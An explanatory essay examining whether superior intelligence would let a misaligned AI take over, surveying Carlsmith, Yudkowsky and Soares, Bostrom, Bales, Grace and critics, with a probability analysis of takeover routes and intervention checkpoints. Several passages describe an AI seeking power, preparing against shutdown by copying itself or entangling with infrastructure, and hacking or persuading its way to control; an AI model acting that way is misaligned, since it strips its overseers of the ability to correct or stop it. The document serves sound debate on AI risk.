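# Intelligence and physical power in AI takeover arguments

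## What is the "power of intelligence" premise?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Writers on AI have debated whether this could happen since at least the 2000s. Most arguments that it could happen involve a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Such an AI starts out as a program running on computers, and to take over it would have to gain control of factories, weapons or the people who run them. To argue that it could, writers usually rely on the "power of intelligence" premise, the general claim that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings enough power to overcome human resistance.

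Proponents hold that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could take over, and many find the premise close to obvious. Critics find it doubtful, or at least incomplete, and ask for a pathway, meaning the causal steps by which an AI running on computers would gain control of physical resources or force.

### The steps of the argument

Stripped down, the takeover argument runs like this:

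1. Companies or governments build AI systems that make plans and outperform the best humans at work such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of those systems have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Those systems seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. They get it in spite of human resistance, and they keep it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). He divided it into six claims about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Two of them, that such systems become feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them, belong to step 1. Steps 2, 3 and 4 get one claim each. The sixth claim is a value judgement that the permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction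 of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six claims are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to a capable opponent that wants power, but they don't show that it would win, since plenty of capable people and states have wanted far more power than they got. Carlsmith acknowledges this, calling the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". He discusses eleven factors that would affect it, including secrecy, money, computing resources, automated factories and human labour. Many of these have constraints. Skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its time, and new technology may require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. An AI that beats the best individual worker may still lose to the best human organisations, which will have good tools and perhaps AI systems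 of their own.

Shorter versions of the argument cover step 4 more briefly. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a February 2026 essay from the newsletter The Linchpin, ends with superhuman systems reshaping the world to suit themselves. Its author gives two reasons why people might die: the AIs might kill them to prevent interference, or the deaths might be a side effect of some other project. Both reasons concern motive. To explain how the AIs would succeed, the author appeals to "ordinary strategic logic" that applies to any far more powerful agent. The author comes closest to describing a pathway earlier in the essay, predicting that companies and armies will put AI in charge of robots, drones and factories because doing so benefits them.

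The premise also bears on step 3. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI can rationally attempt takeover only if it believes it has a realistic chance of success. In the classic picture, the AI can win easily and by many methods, so it risks little by trying. If winning is doubtful, an AI with the same goals may do better by behaving well. Weakening step 4 therefore also weakens step 3, at least for AIs that judge their own chances accurately.

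### Three statements of the premise

The phrase "power of intelligence" is the title of a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay retells evolution as an arms race of claws, shells and venoms, into which "Squishy Things" arrive with none of these. An observer at the time would have ruled out their ever making steel, because soft fingers cannot cut stone and soft bodies cannot melt metal, and would have found the idea of their altering DNA ridiculous. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone thinks an AI on the internet can do nothing of interest "unless a human programmer builds it a robot body". He says people who argue that intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". He argues that money and charisma are also products of minds, so they are no evidence of a limit on what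 minds can do.

The essay is a good argument against concluding that something cannot be done because nobody can see how to do it. It is weaker on how large an advantage a single program would need against opponents who already have weapons, and on how long it would take. Yudkowsky's story covers a whole species over five million years, and it leaves both questions open.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence "could become very powerful", and that the fate of humanity would then depend on it much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. He also supplied the technical term for the crucial lead, a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means that one party is so far ahead, in technology and otherwise, that it could dominate the whole world. Since a party with this advantage can win by definition,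 the substantive claim is that superior intelligence would produce one.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group on the book discussed how large a lead a project would need to dominate the world. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A member objected that this was too strong, since a project could instead overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies. Paul Christiano, later head of alignment at OpenAI, answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Discussing the Manhattan Project, one member thought the United States could have dominated the world with its early monopoly on atomic bombs. Another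 doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry. Christiano thought a decisive lead was plausible if AI capabilities jumped quickly and took the world by surprise, but that otherwise AI was much like other technologies in this respect.

Carlsmith's statement is the most cautious of the three. As a "backdrop" to the worry, he describes intelligent agency as "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world" and building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire". He uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and says he does not mean a general capacity for achieving objectives.

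### Power to and power over

Even if an AI becomes very powerful, humanity might lose nothing as a result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) works out what else must be true for humanity to lose. He distinguishes *power to*, the ability to bring things about, from *power over*, the ability to make others comply. Someone always loses when *power over* is illegitimate, but *power to* can increase without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and the patients benefit too.

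The usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern the power to do things, rather than power over others. Carlsmith, for example, defines power roughly as whatever is useful to many kinds of agents with many kinds of goals. So it is a mistake to argue that AI will gain power, that one side's power is the other side's loss, and that humanity will therefore lose, because only the second step is about power over others.

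Bales finds two better arguments. An AI might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off and building a rival. Both arguments require the AI to be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their interference. The arguments are also strongest if force serves the AI better than trade, which is far from certain because force invites people to retaliate with whatever AI systems they still control.

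The other argument does not depend on such a zone, because an AI can harm people without commanding them, by taking resources they need or by changing the world in ways that are bad for them. Whether it would do so depends largely on how broad its goals are. A stock-trading system whose only goal is to give good advice on one trade within the next minute has little use for the world's land and energy, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might have a use for all of it.

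Accounts of takeover also differ on what people would lose. Bales distinguishes domination (AI holds illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build decent lives for themselves) and disenfranchisement (humanity has no influence over the course of civilisation). Most writers on takeover use *disempowerment* to mean the last of these, humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future. People may survive disempowerment and even live well. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. *Extinction*, the death of every human being, is a more extreme outcome and needs a further argument, although Bales notes that disempowerment would make it more likely by taking power from the people who now care about preventing it.

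Bales ends with a list of ten claims that bear on whether radical disempowerment would follow. Three of them are reasons AI systems would be well placed to gain power: they would be more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they would outnumber humans, and humans would voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. Only the first is about intelligence. Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's boldest assumptions hold, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative. His paper mostly assumes that AI gains great power and asks what would follow, so it is not evidence for the premise.

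### A weak form and a strong form

People who argue about the premise often have different claims in mind. The weak version, which few would deny, is that the more intelligent party can gain power more easily, other things being equal. The strong version is that a sufficiently intelligent party can gain power from any starting point, even if it is a program with no money, machines or allies and its opponents are alert.

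*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of Bostrom's argument, contains the strong form of the premise almost word for word. It restates the argument as a series of propositions, the first of which is that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and will determine the fate of the world. Benthall provisionally accepted this proposition because examining it was beyond the scope of his paper, and instead attacked the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. For a long time, much of the debate similarly focused more on whether superintelligence would arrive than on what it could do once it arrived.

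The definition of intelligence can hide the difference between the two forms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He then saw a problem, which he described in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). By that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means getting what one wants, the strong form is true by definition, and it doesn't help predict what a machine that excels at physics and programming could do to an army. With a narrower definition like Carlsmith's, the premise becomes a claim about the world that could be false. Patel thinks that real power comes mostly from authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate with whoever holds them. He does not deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills,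 but he argues that training on tasks like coding is not strongly correlated with power.

The takeover argument needs a premise stronger than the weak form but weaker than the strong form. A modest edge in intelligence can lose to numbers, weapons or an early warning, but no real system has to start from nothing. The AI's advantage has to be large enough for it to take over from the position it actually occupies, which depends on how many copies are running, what machines they control and how closely people watch them. Carlsmith's version likewise makes success depend on both the system's capability and the opposition it meets, and he warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable". The more control people have already handed over, the smaller the advantage the AI needs. Refuting the strong form therefore doesn't show that takeover is impossible, and examples of clever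 people outwitting stronger ones support little beyond the weak form.

### The warnings of September 2026

These distinctions mostly concerned specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, Fortune).

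The warnings were about more than one outcome. Hubinger was speaking of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

Some commentators rejected the premise along with the conclusion. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He added that people would in any case have many ways to fight back, including comparably powerful AIs on their side. The first point concerns the AI's goals, while in the second he denied that any single AI would have the lead the argument requires.

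Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asks "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a centralisation of power that might bring down civilisation. This answer names kinds of harm but omits most of the steps by which a computer would cause them.

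## Must a takeover argument name its pathway?

Proponents had heard the question "how, exactly?" for well over a decade before Axios asked it in September 2026, and some had asked it themselves. Whether they need to answer it depends partly on what the answer is for. Someone who only wants to know whether takeover is possible needs far less detail than someone who wants to prevent it.

### How the demand arose

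The blogger Alexander Kruel was an early critic on this point, and titled one of his posts "AI vs. humanity and the lack of concrete scenarios". He also tried to supply such scenarios himself, in a series covering deceptive replacement of the human workforce, an elite cabal, social engineering, insect-sized drones and biological warfare.

In 2014, Katja Grace, writing for the AI safety organization MIRI on the discussion site LessWrong, posted a *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. She acknowledged that every takeover scenario needs some way for an AI to go from being an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" to controlling physical resources. In MIRI's classic story, by Yudkowsky, an AI orders custom DNA by mail and works up to molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules). Grace asked what an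 AI could do without that route. She wanted suggestions that started with an AI on an internet-connected computer and ended with substantial physical resources or manufacturing capacity, preferably using only technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. She wrote that concrete scenarios would help people prepare and would probably motivate them more than abstract arguments. But she also maintained that people can reason a good deal about takeover without any particular picture of it.

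The remark about motivation made some readers suspicious. One called the post a request for scary stories and compared the likely results to the "underpants gnomes" of the cartoon *South Park*, whose business plan goes from collecting underpants to profit with only a question mark in between. This reader wanted a couple of pages on the assumed level of technology and the AI's energy needs, hardware needs and motives before any analysis started. Another reader offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, takes over the calculations of every big company and so rules the world. The parody was meant to show that the powers such stories credit to the AI would come from the underlying technology even without an AI.

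Other readers did propose mechanisms. In one, the AI exploits a known software flaw, searches each captured computer for passwords and signing keys, and eventually pushes out an update that gives it control of nearly every machine, including factory robots. A sceptic cited Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its operators could wreck equipment, but they could not use the Iranian nuclear programme to build and launch bombs. In another proposal, the AI grows rich by running a very successful company. Someone objected that a chief executive has power only within the role, so the AI could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Both sceptics could accept that an AI might break into computers or make money and still deny that this would lead to control of physical force.

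Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, later listed gaps in the whole argument for existential risk. In her outline, the takeover step rests on at least one of two claims: that superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly, for example by designing powerful technology, or that it would gradually accumulate power because its greater intelligence makes resources easier to get. She may call something a gap even if she thinks someone can probably fill it but doesn't know how, so a gap is not necessarily a fatal flaw.

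Several of the gaps Grace identifies are unknown quantities. For instance, nobody has established how strongly AI systems are pushed to pursue goals, or how strong that pressure would have to be to cause a disaster. It is also unknown how large an advantage an AI would need to take over. To make the critics' side more concrete, Grace follows each gap with a description of a world in which it turns out to matter. In one, AI systems direct traffic, make films and plan strategy for Walmart, and none of them shows any interest in remaking the universe.

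David Chapman, who has written a book critical of AI, complained that writers on AI risk take it for granted that superintelligence brings superpowers, and rarely examine which powers or how they would work. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, summed up the usual account of what a superintelligence could do as "pretty much anything", and said he did not find this obvious. The geneticist Preston Estep objected with the phrase "then a miracle occurs", from a cartoon in which a scientist has written those words in the middle of a proof. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tried to answer the complaint in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but a review in Lawfare listed three questions the book had not conclusively settled, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

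### What the critics want

These complaints run together at least four requests:

1. Show that some route from software to physical control exists.
2. Explain the mechanism at each step, including the steps at which people would resist.
3. Say how probable success is.
4. Identify the points at which people could intervene.

A single coherent story is enough to show that a route exists, even if nobody expects events to follow it. Yudkowsky offered the DNA story in this spirit, as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, in answer to people who think a program without a body can't affect the physical world at all. Chapman's complaint is about mechanism, which is much harder to supply because every step has to work with the tools available at the time and against whatever opposition it provokes. A story can fail at one step even if all the others are convincing.

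Estimating a probability doesn't require knowing the mechanism. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire in a house without knowing which appliance would start it, because insurers have records of many fires. Nobody has records of superintelligences, so any estimate has to come from an argument, as Carlsmith's did. How precise the estimate must be depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares need strong support for their view that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods.

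A recommendation not to build a superintelligence needs less support than a prediction that it would take over. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a broadly favourable review of the book, accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. He thinks it makes no practical difference whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%, because any of these would be reason enough to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that readers who can't judge whether their argument succeeds can at least see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". If that is right, a critic who shows only that the pathway is unproven has not shown that building superintelligence is safe.

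People who want to intervene need the most detail. A government that wants to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to keep AI away from certain weapons, has to know that those are the places to guard. The general claim that an AI would find some way to take over doesn't help the government identify them. That claim supports only one policy, which is to prevent anyone from building the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this in the form of an international agreement to halt AI progress.

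### The proponents' reply

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls, and an outcome can be an easy call even when the details are hard ones. Nobody can say which numbers a lottery player will pick or which will come up, but almost anyone can predict that the player won't win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it lands in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt.

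Their best-known example is chess. A club player facing Stockfish, the top chess program, can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would be able to play as well as it does. She can still predict, with near certainty, that she will lose. MIRI's *The Problem* explains that Stockfish always plays to win but is extremely flexible about how, so an opponent who blocks one plan soon faces another. Showing that a particular plan would fail therefore changes the forecast very little. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so.

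The example of an army in 1825 is meant to show why the pathway of a takeover is so hard to predict. Suppose its officers learn that they will soon fight an army from two centuries later. They might guess that the enemy will have better muskets and faster ships, but they couldn't guess at nuclear weapons or guided missiles, which depend on physics that nobody in 1825 knew. They would be wrong to refuse to worry until someone described a believable weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to be in this position, facing "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and they compare it to the Aztecs' first encounter with guns. If they are right, requiring a pathway made of familiar parts rules out the pathways they think most likely.

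Proponents add that an AI could take many routes, meaning general approaches such as hacking, bribery or a new weapon. The AI needs only one to work, so its opponents have to block them all. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on any single story, including the extinction scenario that takes up the second part of their own book. In the online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they point out that each choice in a scenario may be plausible while the scenario as a whole is very unlikely. With invented numbers, if a story has ten turning points and each is 70% likely to go as told, the whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true. The same holds for any detailed account of the next decade, including one in which everything goes well. They say the outcome can still be more predictable than the pathway, because "many paths lead to the same destination". Quirk thinks including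 the story was a risk, since readers who quibble with its details may not know whether they are answering the book's thesis.

### How far the chess comparison holds

This reply is right that a good prediction doesn't have to name a pathway, but in each of the examples, something else supports the prediction. The lottery is known to have an enormous number of possible draws, the ice cube obeys the laws of heat, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Not knowing the details doesn't itself support a prediction. In a game between two equally strong players, nobody can predict the moves or the winner. In the takeover argument, the support has to come from the "power of intelligence" premise. Chess illustrates what it would mean for that premise to be true, but is very weak evidence that it is.

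Chess also has fixed rules, and both players start with the same pieces. If an engine starts with few enough pieces, its human opponent becomes the favourite. Stockfish can't beat even a beginner with only a king, because a lone king can never give checkmate. The handicap needed depends on the human, and it is larger for a stronger engine. Critics who ask for a pathway are in effect asking how many pieces the AI has at the start. Proponents may reply that it will have plenty, since companies are giving AI systems money, tools and access to networks. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on facts about the world that the chess comparison leaves out.

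The fixed rules also let an engine work out exactly what each move would lead to without playing it. Much of the physical world is harder to predict, because people can hide information, new technology may need experiments, and tiny differences in chaotic systems grow until prediction fails. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected to the point about chaos. People can't predict the weather very far ahead, but they have found ways to handle whatever weather comes, and an expert pinball player wins by keeping the machine out of its more chaotic states. So uncertainty doesn't make skill useless, but it probably makes a given advantage in skill less useful than it would be in chess.

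Both sides also have more options outside chess. An AI could bribe people or make a thousand copies of itself, and its opponents could cut off its electricity. It is hard to say in general which side gains more.

A superintelligence wouldn't have to be flawless to win. An AI would surely make mistakes, but that doesn't undermine the comparison with Stockfish, which also makes mistakes and still beats people. The discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve and computers can't, because the computers get lost among the branching possibilities.

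The story of the 1825 army has much the same gap as the chess comparison. The officers should expect to lose if they know that the enemy has the weapons of 2025 and the industry that made them. They would have much less reason to expect defeat if they knew only that a very clever person opposed them. The story assumes that the enemy already has the weapons and industry, but the dispute is over whether a new AI would gain a comparable lead, and how quickly.

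Comparisons with real conquests often have the same weakness. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, uses the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. The analogy compares the AI to the Normans, who turned a small base of resources into lasting control. Their victory is evidence that a small force with better tactics can beat a larger power, but the Normans arrived with an army, and the example doesn't explain how a program would get one.

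Some also worry that a claim with no specified route is too hard to refute. Whenever a critic shows that one route fails, a proponent can say that the AI would use another. Crawford, crediting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described the claim that an AI would outwit every countermeasure as a "fully general counterargument", meaning that it could be used against any proposed safeguard, whatever its merits. Someone replied that this doesn't make the claim invalid, since a person whose opponent has more options and knows how to use them really is in trouble.

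The claim about superintelligence is hard to test mainly because nobody can safely run the test, not because the claim leaves out the route. "Stockfish will beat you" also leaves out the route, but anyone can test it by playing a game. Yudkowsky and Soares make this problem a central theme of their book. They argue that people can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas then have to work on the first try on an AI that is strong enough. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and can come from what weaker AIs manage to do, the feasibility of parts of particular routes, and obstacles that many routes would share.

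### The saboteur and the ship

LessWrong readers have argued about whether takeover should seem less likely if critics show that the proponents' favourite example wouldn't work. The argument took place in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a post by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. The post examined Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example and described severe engineering obstacles to it. In the comments, titotal said that the post investigated one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

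One commenter thought the post should still make a difference, and gave the example of Alice, who keeps saying a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, a boiler expert, explains why they won't. Alice accepts this but says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter granted that she could be right, but argued that people who notice she has changed the mechanism and kept the conclusion should trust the conclusion somewhat less, particularly if she had repeated the original mechanism many times.

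Another commenter thought this misdescribed the argument. The original theory, they said, was that a saboteur would sink the ship. Exploding the boilers was one possible answer when people asked how anyone could do that, and was never the reason for expecting sabotage. To bring the analogy closer to Yudkowsky's writing, the commenter imagined a long written warning that the saboteur is MacGyver, the television hero who escapes every predicament by improvising devices from whatever is at hand. The boilers are the warning's standard example. Learning that they are safe, the commenter said, would not measurably change the probability that the ship sinks.

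The critic replied that if people who believe MacGyver could sink the ship proposed the ten clearest ways he could do it, and all ten turned out to be impossible, everyone should become less confident that he could. If so, ruling out just one of those ways should also lower their confidence, by a smaller amount.

This last argument is nearly right. If losing all ten examples lowers the probability, then at least one of the ten successive losses must lower it, though not necessarily the loss of the boilers. But if the ten are roughly alike as evidence, each loss should lower it somewhat, and losing an example that people chose for its clarity should lower it more than losing an obscure one.

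The analogy also relies heavily on the choice of MacGyver. Viewers have watched him succeed by a different method in each episode, so they have excellent evidence of his general ability, separate from the boiler example. No such record exists for superintelligence. Proponents have other grounds for the general claim, such as what human intelligence has achieved, and how much a failed example matters depends on how strong those grounds are. Someone who found the general claim plausible mainly because the nanotechnology story seemed to prove that a route existed would lose much of their reason to believe it if that story failed.

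Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that the example has failed. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their online supplement, they still defend the possibility of microscopic factories that copy themselves.

### The arithmetic of many routes

An example with invented numbers shows how much one failure should matter. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, each with a 20% chance of being workable, and that they are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. If a critic then proves that one route is impossible, the chance that at least one of the remaining nine works is about 87%. In this case the defender of MacGyver is right, and the refutation hardly matters.

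Now suppose that we don't know which of two equally likely kinds of world we live in. In a resistant world, something makes takeover difficult by any method and each route has only a 2% chance of working, while in a vulnerable world there is no such obstacle and each route has a 38% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, each route has a 20% chance, as before. The chance that at least one of the ten routes works is 18% in the resistant world and 99% in the vulnerable one, which averages to 59%.

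This time, proving that one route is impossible both removes that route and gives evidence about which world this is. A given route fails 98% of the time in the resistant world and 62% of the time in the vulnerable one. Since the two worlds started out equally likely, the probability of the resistant world rises from 50% to 98/(98 + 62), or about 61%. With nine routes left, the chance of at least one success is about 17% in the resistant world and 99% in the vulnerable one. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives an overall chance of 48%. The single refutation lowers the chance of takeover by eleven percentage points, compared with about two or three in the earlier case.

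Further refutations widen the difference:

| Assumption | At least one of ten routes works | After one proves impossible | After five prove impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes are independent | 89% | 87% | 67% |
| Routes may share an obstacle | 59% | 48% | 17% |

So both commenters could be reasoning correctly from different assumptions. If routes fail for unrelated reasons, one failure is almost no evidence about the rest. But if they tend to fail for a common reason, each failure is evidence that the reason exists, and a handful of failures can make a likely outcome unlikely. The possibility of a common obstacle also lowers the total probability from 89% to 59% before any route has been refuted, although no individual route has become less likely. People who multiply the failure rates of a long list of routes as if they were independent will overestimate the danger if the routes share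 obstacles.

Proponents may say that an AI would find routes that nobody has listed. Extra routes raise the total probability, but again by less if the routes may share an obstacle. Going from ten routes to twenty raises it from 89% to 99% if the routes are independent, and from 59% to 67% if they may share an obstacle.

Some routes to takeover probably share obstacles that others avoid. If physical experiments are slow and hard to speed up, that hampers every route that needs a new invention but does little to stop an AI that works by persuading people. Close monitoring of AI systems would hamper every route that begins with secret preparation, but not one in which people openly put AI in charge of things. The reason a route fails therefore matters as much as the failure itself. A proposed nanomachine might be impossible because one material is hard to work with, which would barely affect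 other inventions, or because any such project would take decades of trial and error, which would affect many of them.

The calculation also leaves out whether the AI can identify which routes would work. A failed attempt might alert people and end the AI's chances. If it gets only one attempt and can't tell the good routes from the bad, its chance of success is 20% under either assumption, however long the list. "Only one needs to work" is a strong argument if the AI can try repeatedly without detection or can tell in advance which route will succeed. Proponents expect a superintelligence to be very good at predicting which route will succeed, and they may be right, but this is a further claim about its abilities, which the number of routes does not establish.

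A takeover argument doesn't have to name a pathway, but it does need some reason to think that no single obstacle blocks most pathways.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Some critics believe they can point to such obstacles. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, group several of these proposals under the name "checkpoints for intervention". On this view, a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could destroy humanity, and people could stop it at any of them.

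The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the way to deal with the threat is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres, so it would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and humanity would have many chances to reconsider before then. They also argued that it could inflict mass casualties only with access to the right infrastructure, such as autonomous weapons that governments can decline to build. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he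 was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally. A threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, including its own construction, its control of the resources it runs on, the arrival of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down. People have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions. This conclusion is only about what people are able to do, so someone who expects takeover can accept it and still doubt that people will make those decisions. Many who warn about AI accept something like it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, applied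 the same principle in March 2023 when it called for a six-month pause in AI development.

They are sceptical of every checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. They reason that such a system, by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, would probably find resources without human help. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion while impersonating people, and break into military networks through undiscovered software flaws. It would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare, for instance by copying itself to many places or by becoming so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

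In this part of their assessment, Swoboda and colleagues move too quickly from the definition of superintelligence to its success. A superintelligent system outperforms people at cognitive tasks by definition, but critics question whether this would get it into a weapons facility. Swoboda and colleagues list possible means without estimating whether any of them would work. Their answer to the point about resources is weaker still. An AI that got rich on the stock market could buy chips and electricity only if people kept making and selling them, so it would still depend on human labour.

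On the other hand, dependence on people is less of a common obstacle than Richards and his co-authors suggest, because it hinders extinction much more than takeover. An AI that needs people to run the power stations has a reason not to kill everyone, but that need gives it no reason to avoid ruling over them. Bales even counted the wish to use human labour among the motives for seeking power over people.

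Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but they think it rests on two doubtful assumptions. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and the tools researchers use to look inside models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition gives companies a motive to play down the risks. No leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies unwilling to stop then will act more responsibly when the stakes are higher.

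Their before-and-after division also puts some of the checkpoints in a questionable place. They count the fully automated economy and access to weapons among the things that come after superintelligence, but companies and armies can automate factories and weapons well before any superintelligence exists. Whether that happens depends on people's choices, so the definition of superintelligence can't settle it. If people do go ahead, some of the obstacles to a later AI would already be gone.

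An AI might not have to be very intelligent to take over. *Slopworld 2035* is a story in which AI that is dumber than people disempowers and destroys humanity, helped by hype, overconfidence and greed. Its author wrote it in response to the many scenarios in which the AI wins by outsmarting everyone. Someone who watched only for superintelligence would miss such a disaster, so a list of checkpoints also has to include the decisions by which people come to rely on AI systems, however capable those systems are.

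## Does more intelligence bring more power?

The usual evidence for the premise is that intelligence has brought enormous power once already. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people control the forests where chimpanzees live and could wipe them out. Proponents attribute this power to people's greater intelligence and conclude that something more intelligent than people could dominate us in the same way.

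### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parable about this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes it at length. In the parable, gods compete over whose family of species will dominate the Earth. Two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won, and the others can't see why. The scorpion-god points out that the apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god asks where in an ape's body rocket fuel would come from, since "You can't just think your way into orbit". A bacteria-god adds that brains haven't been much of an advantage so far.

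The hominid-god turns out to be right, and the moral is much the same as in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. But the bacteria-god was right about the past. Brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years by then, and no species had used them to take over the planet.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, makes the related objection that the argument relies on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't dominate the leopards, which sometimes kill them. Grace likewise notes that elephants do not rule gnats. If greater intelligence generally brought control, there should be many cases of smarter species controlling less intelligent ones, so something about humans in particular needs explaining.

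Many researchers think culture explains humanity's achievements. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* describes an emerging consensus that these achievements come from people's ability to learn from one another and build on a shared store of knowledge over long periods. Chapman uses this idea against the chimpanzee argument in *Better without AI*. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had suddenly become cleverer.

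Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Almost all of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many other people.

Chapman's dates are too late, though. Hunter-gatherers used fire and spread to Australia and the Americas long before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. The economic historian Brad DeLong dates cumulative culture to at least hundreds of thousands of years ago, and probably millions.

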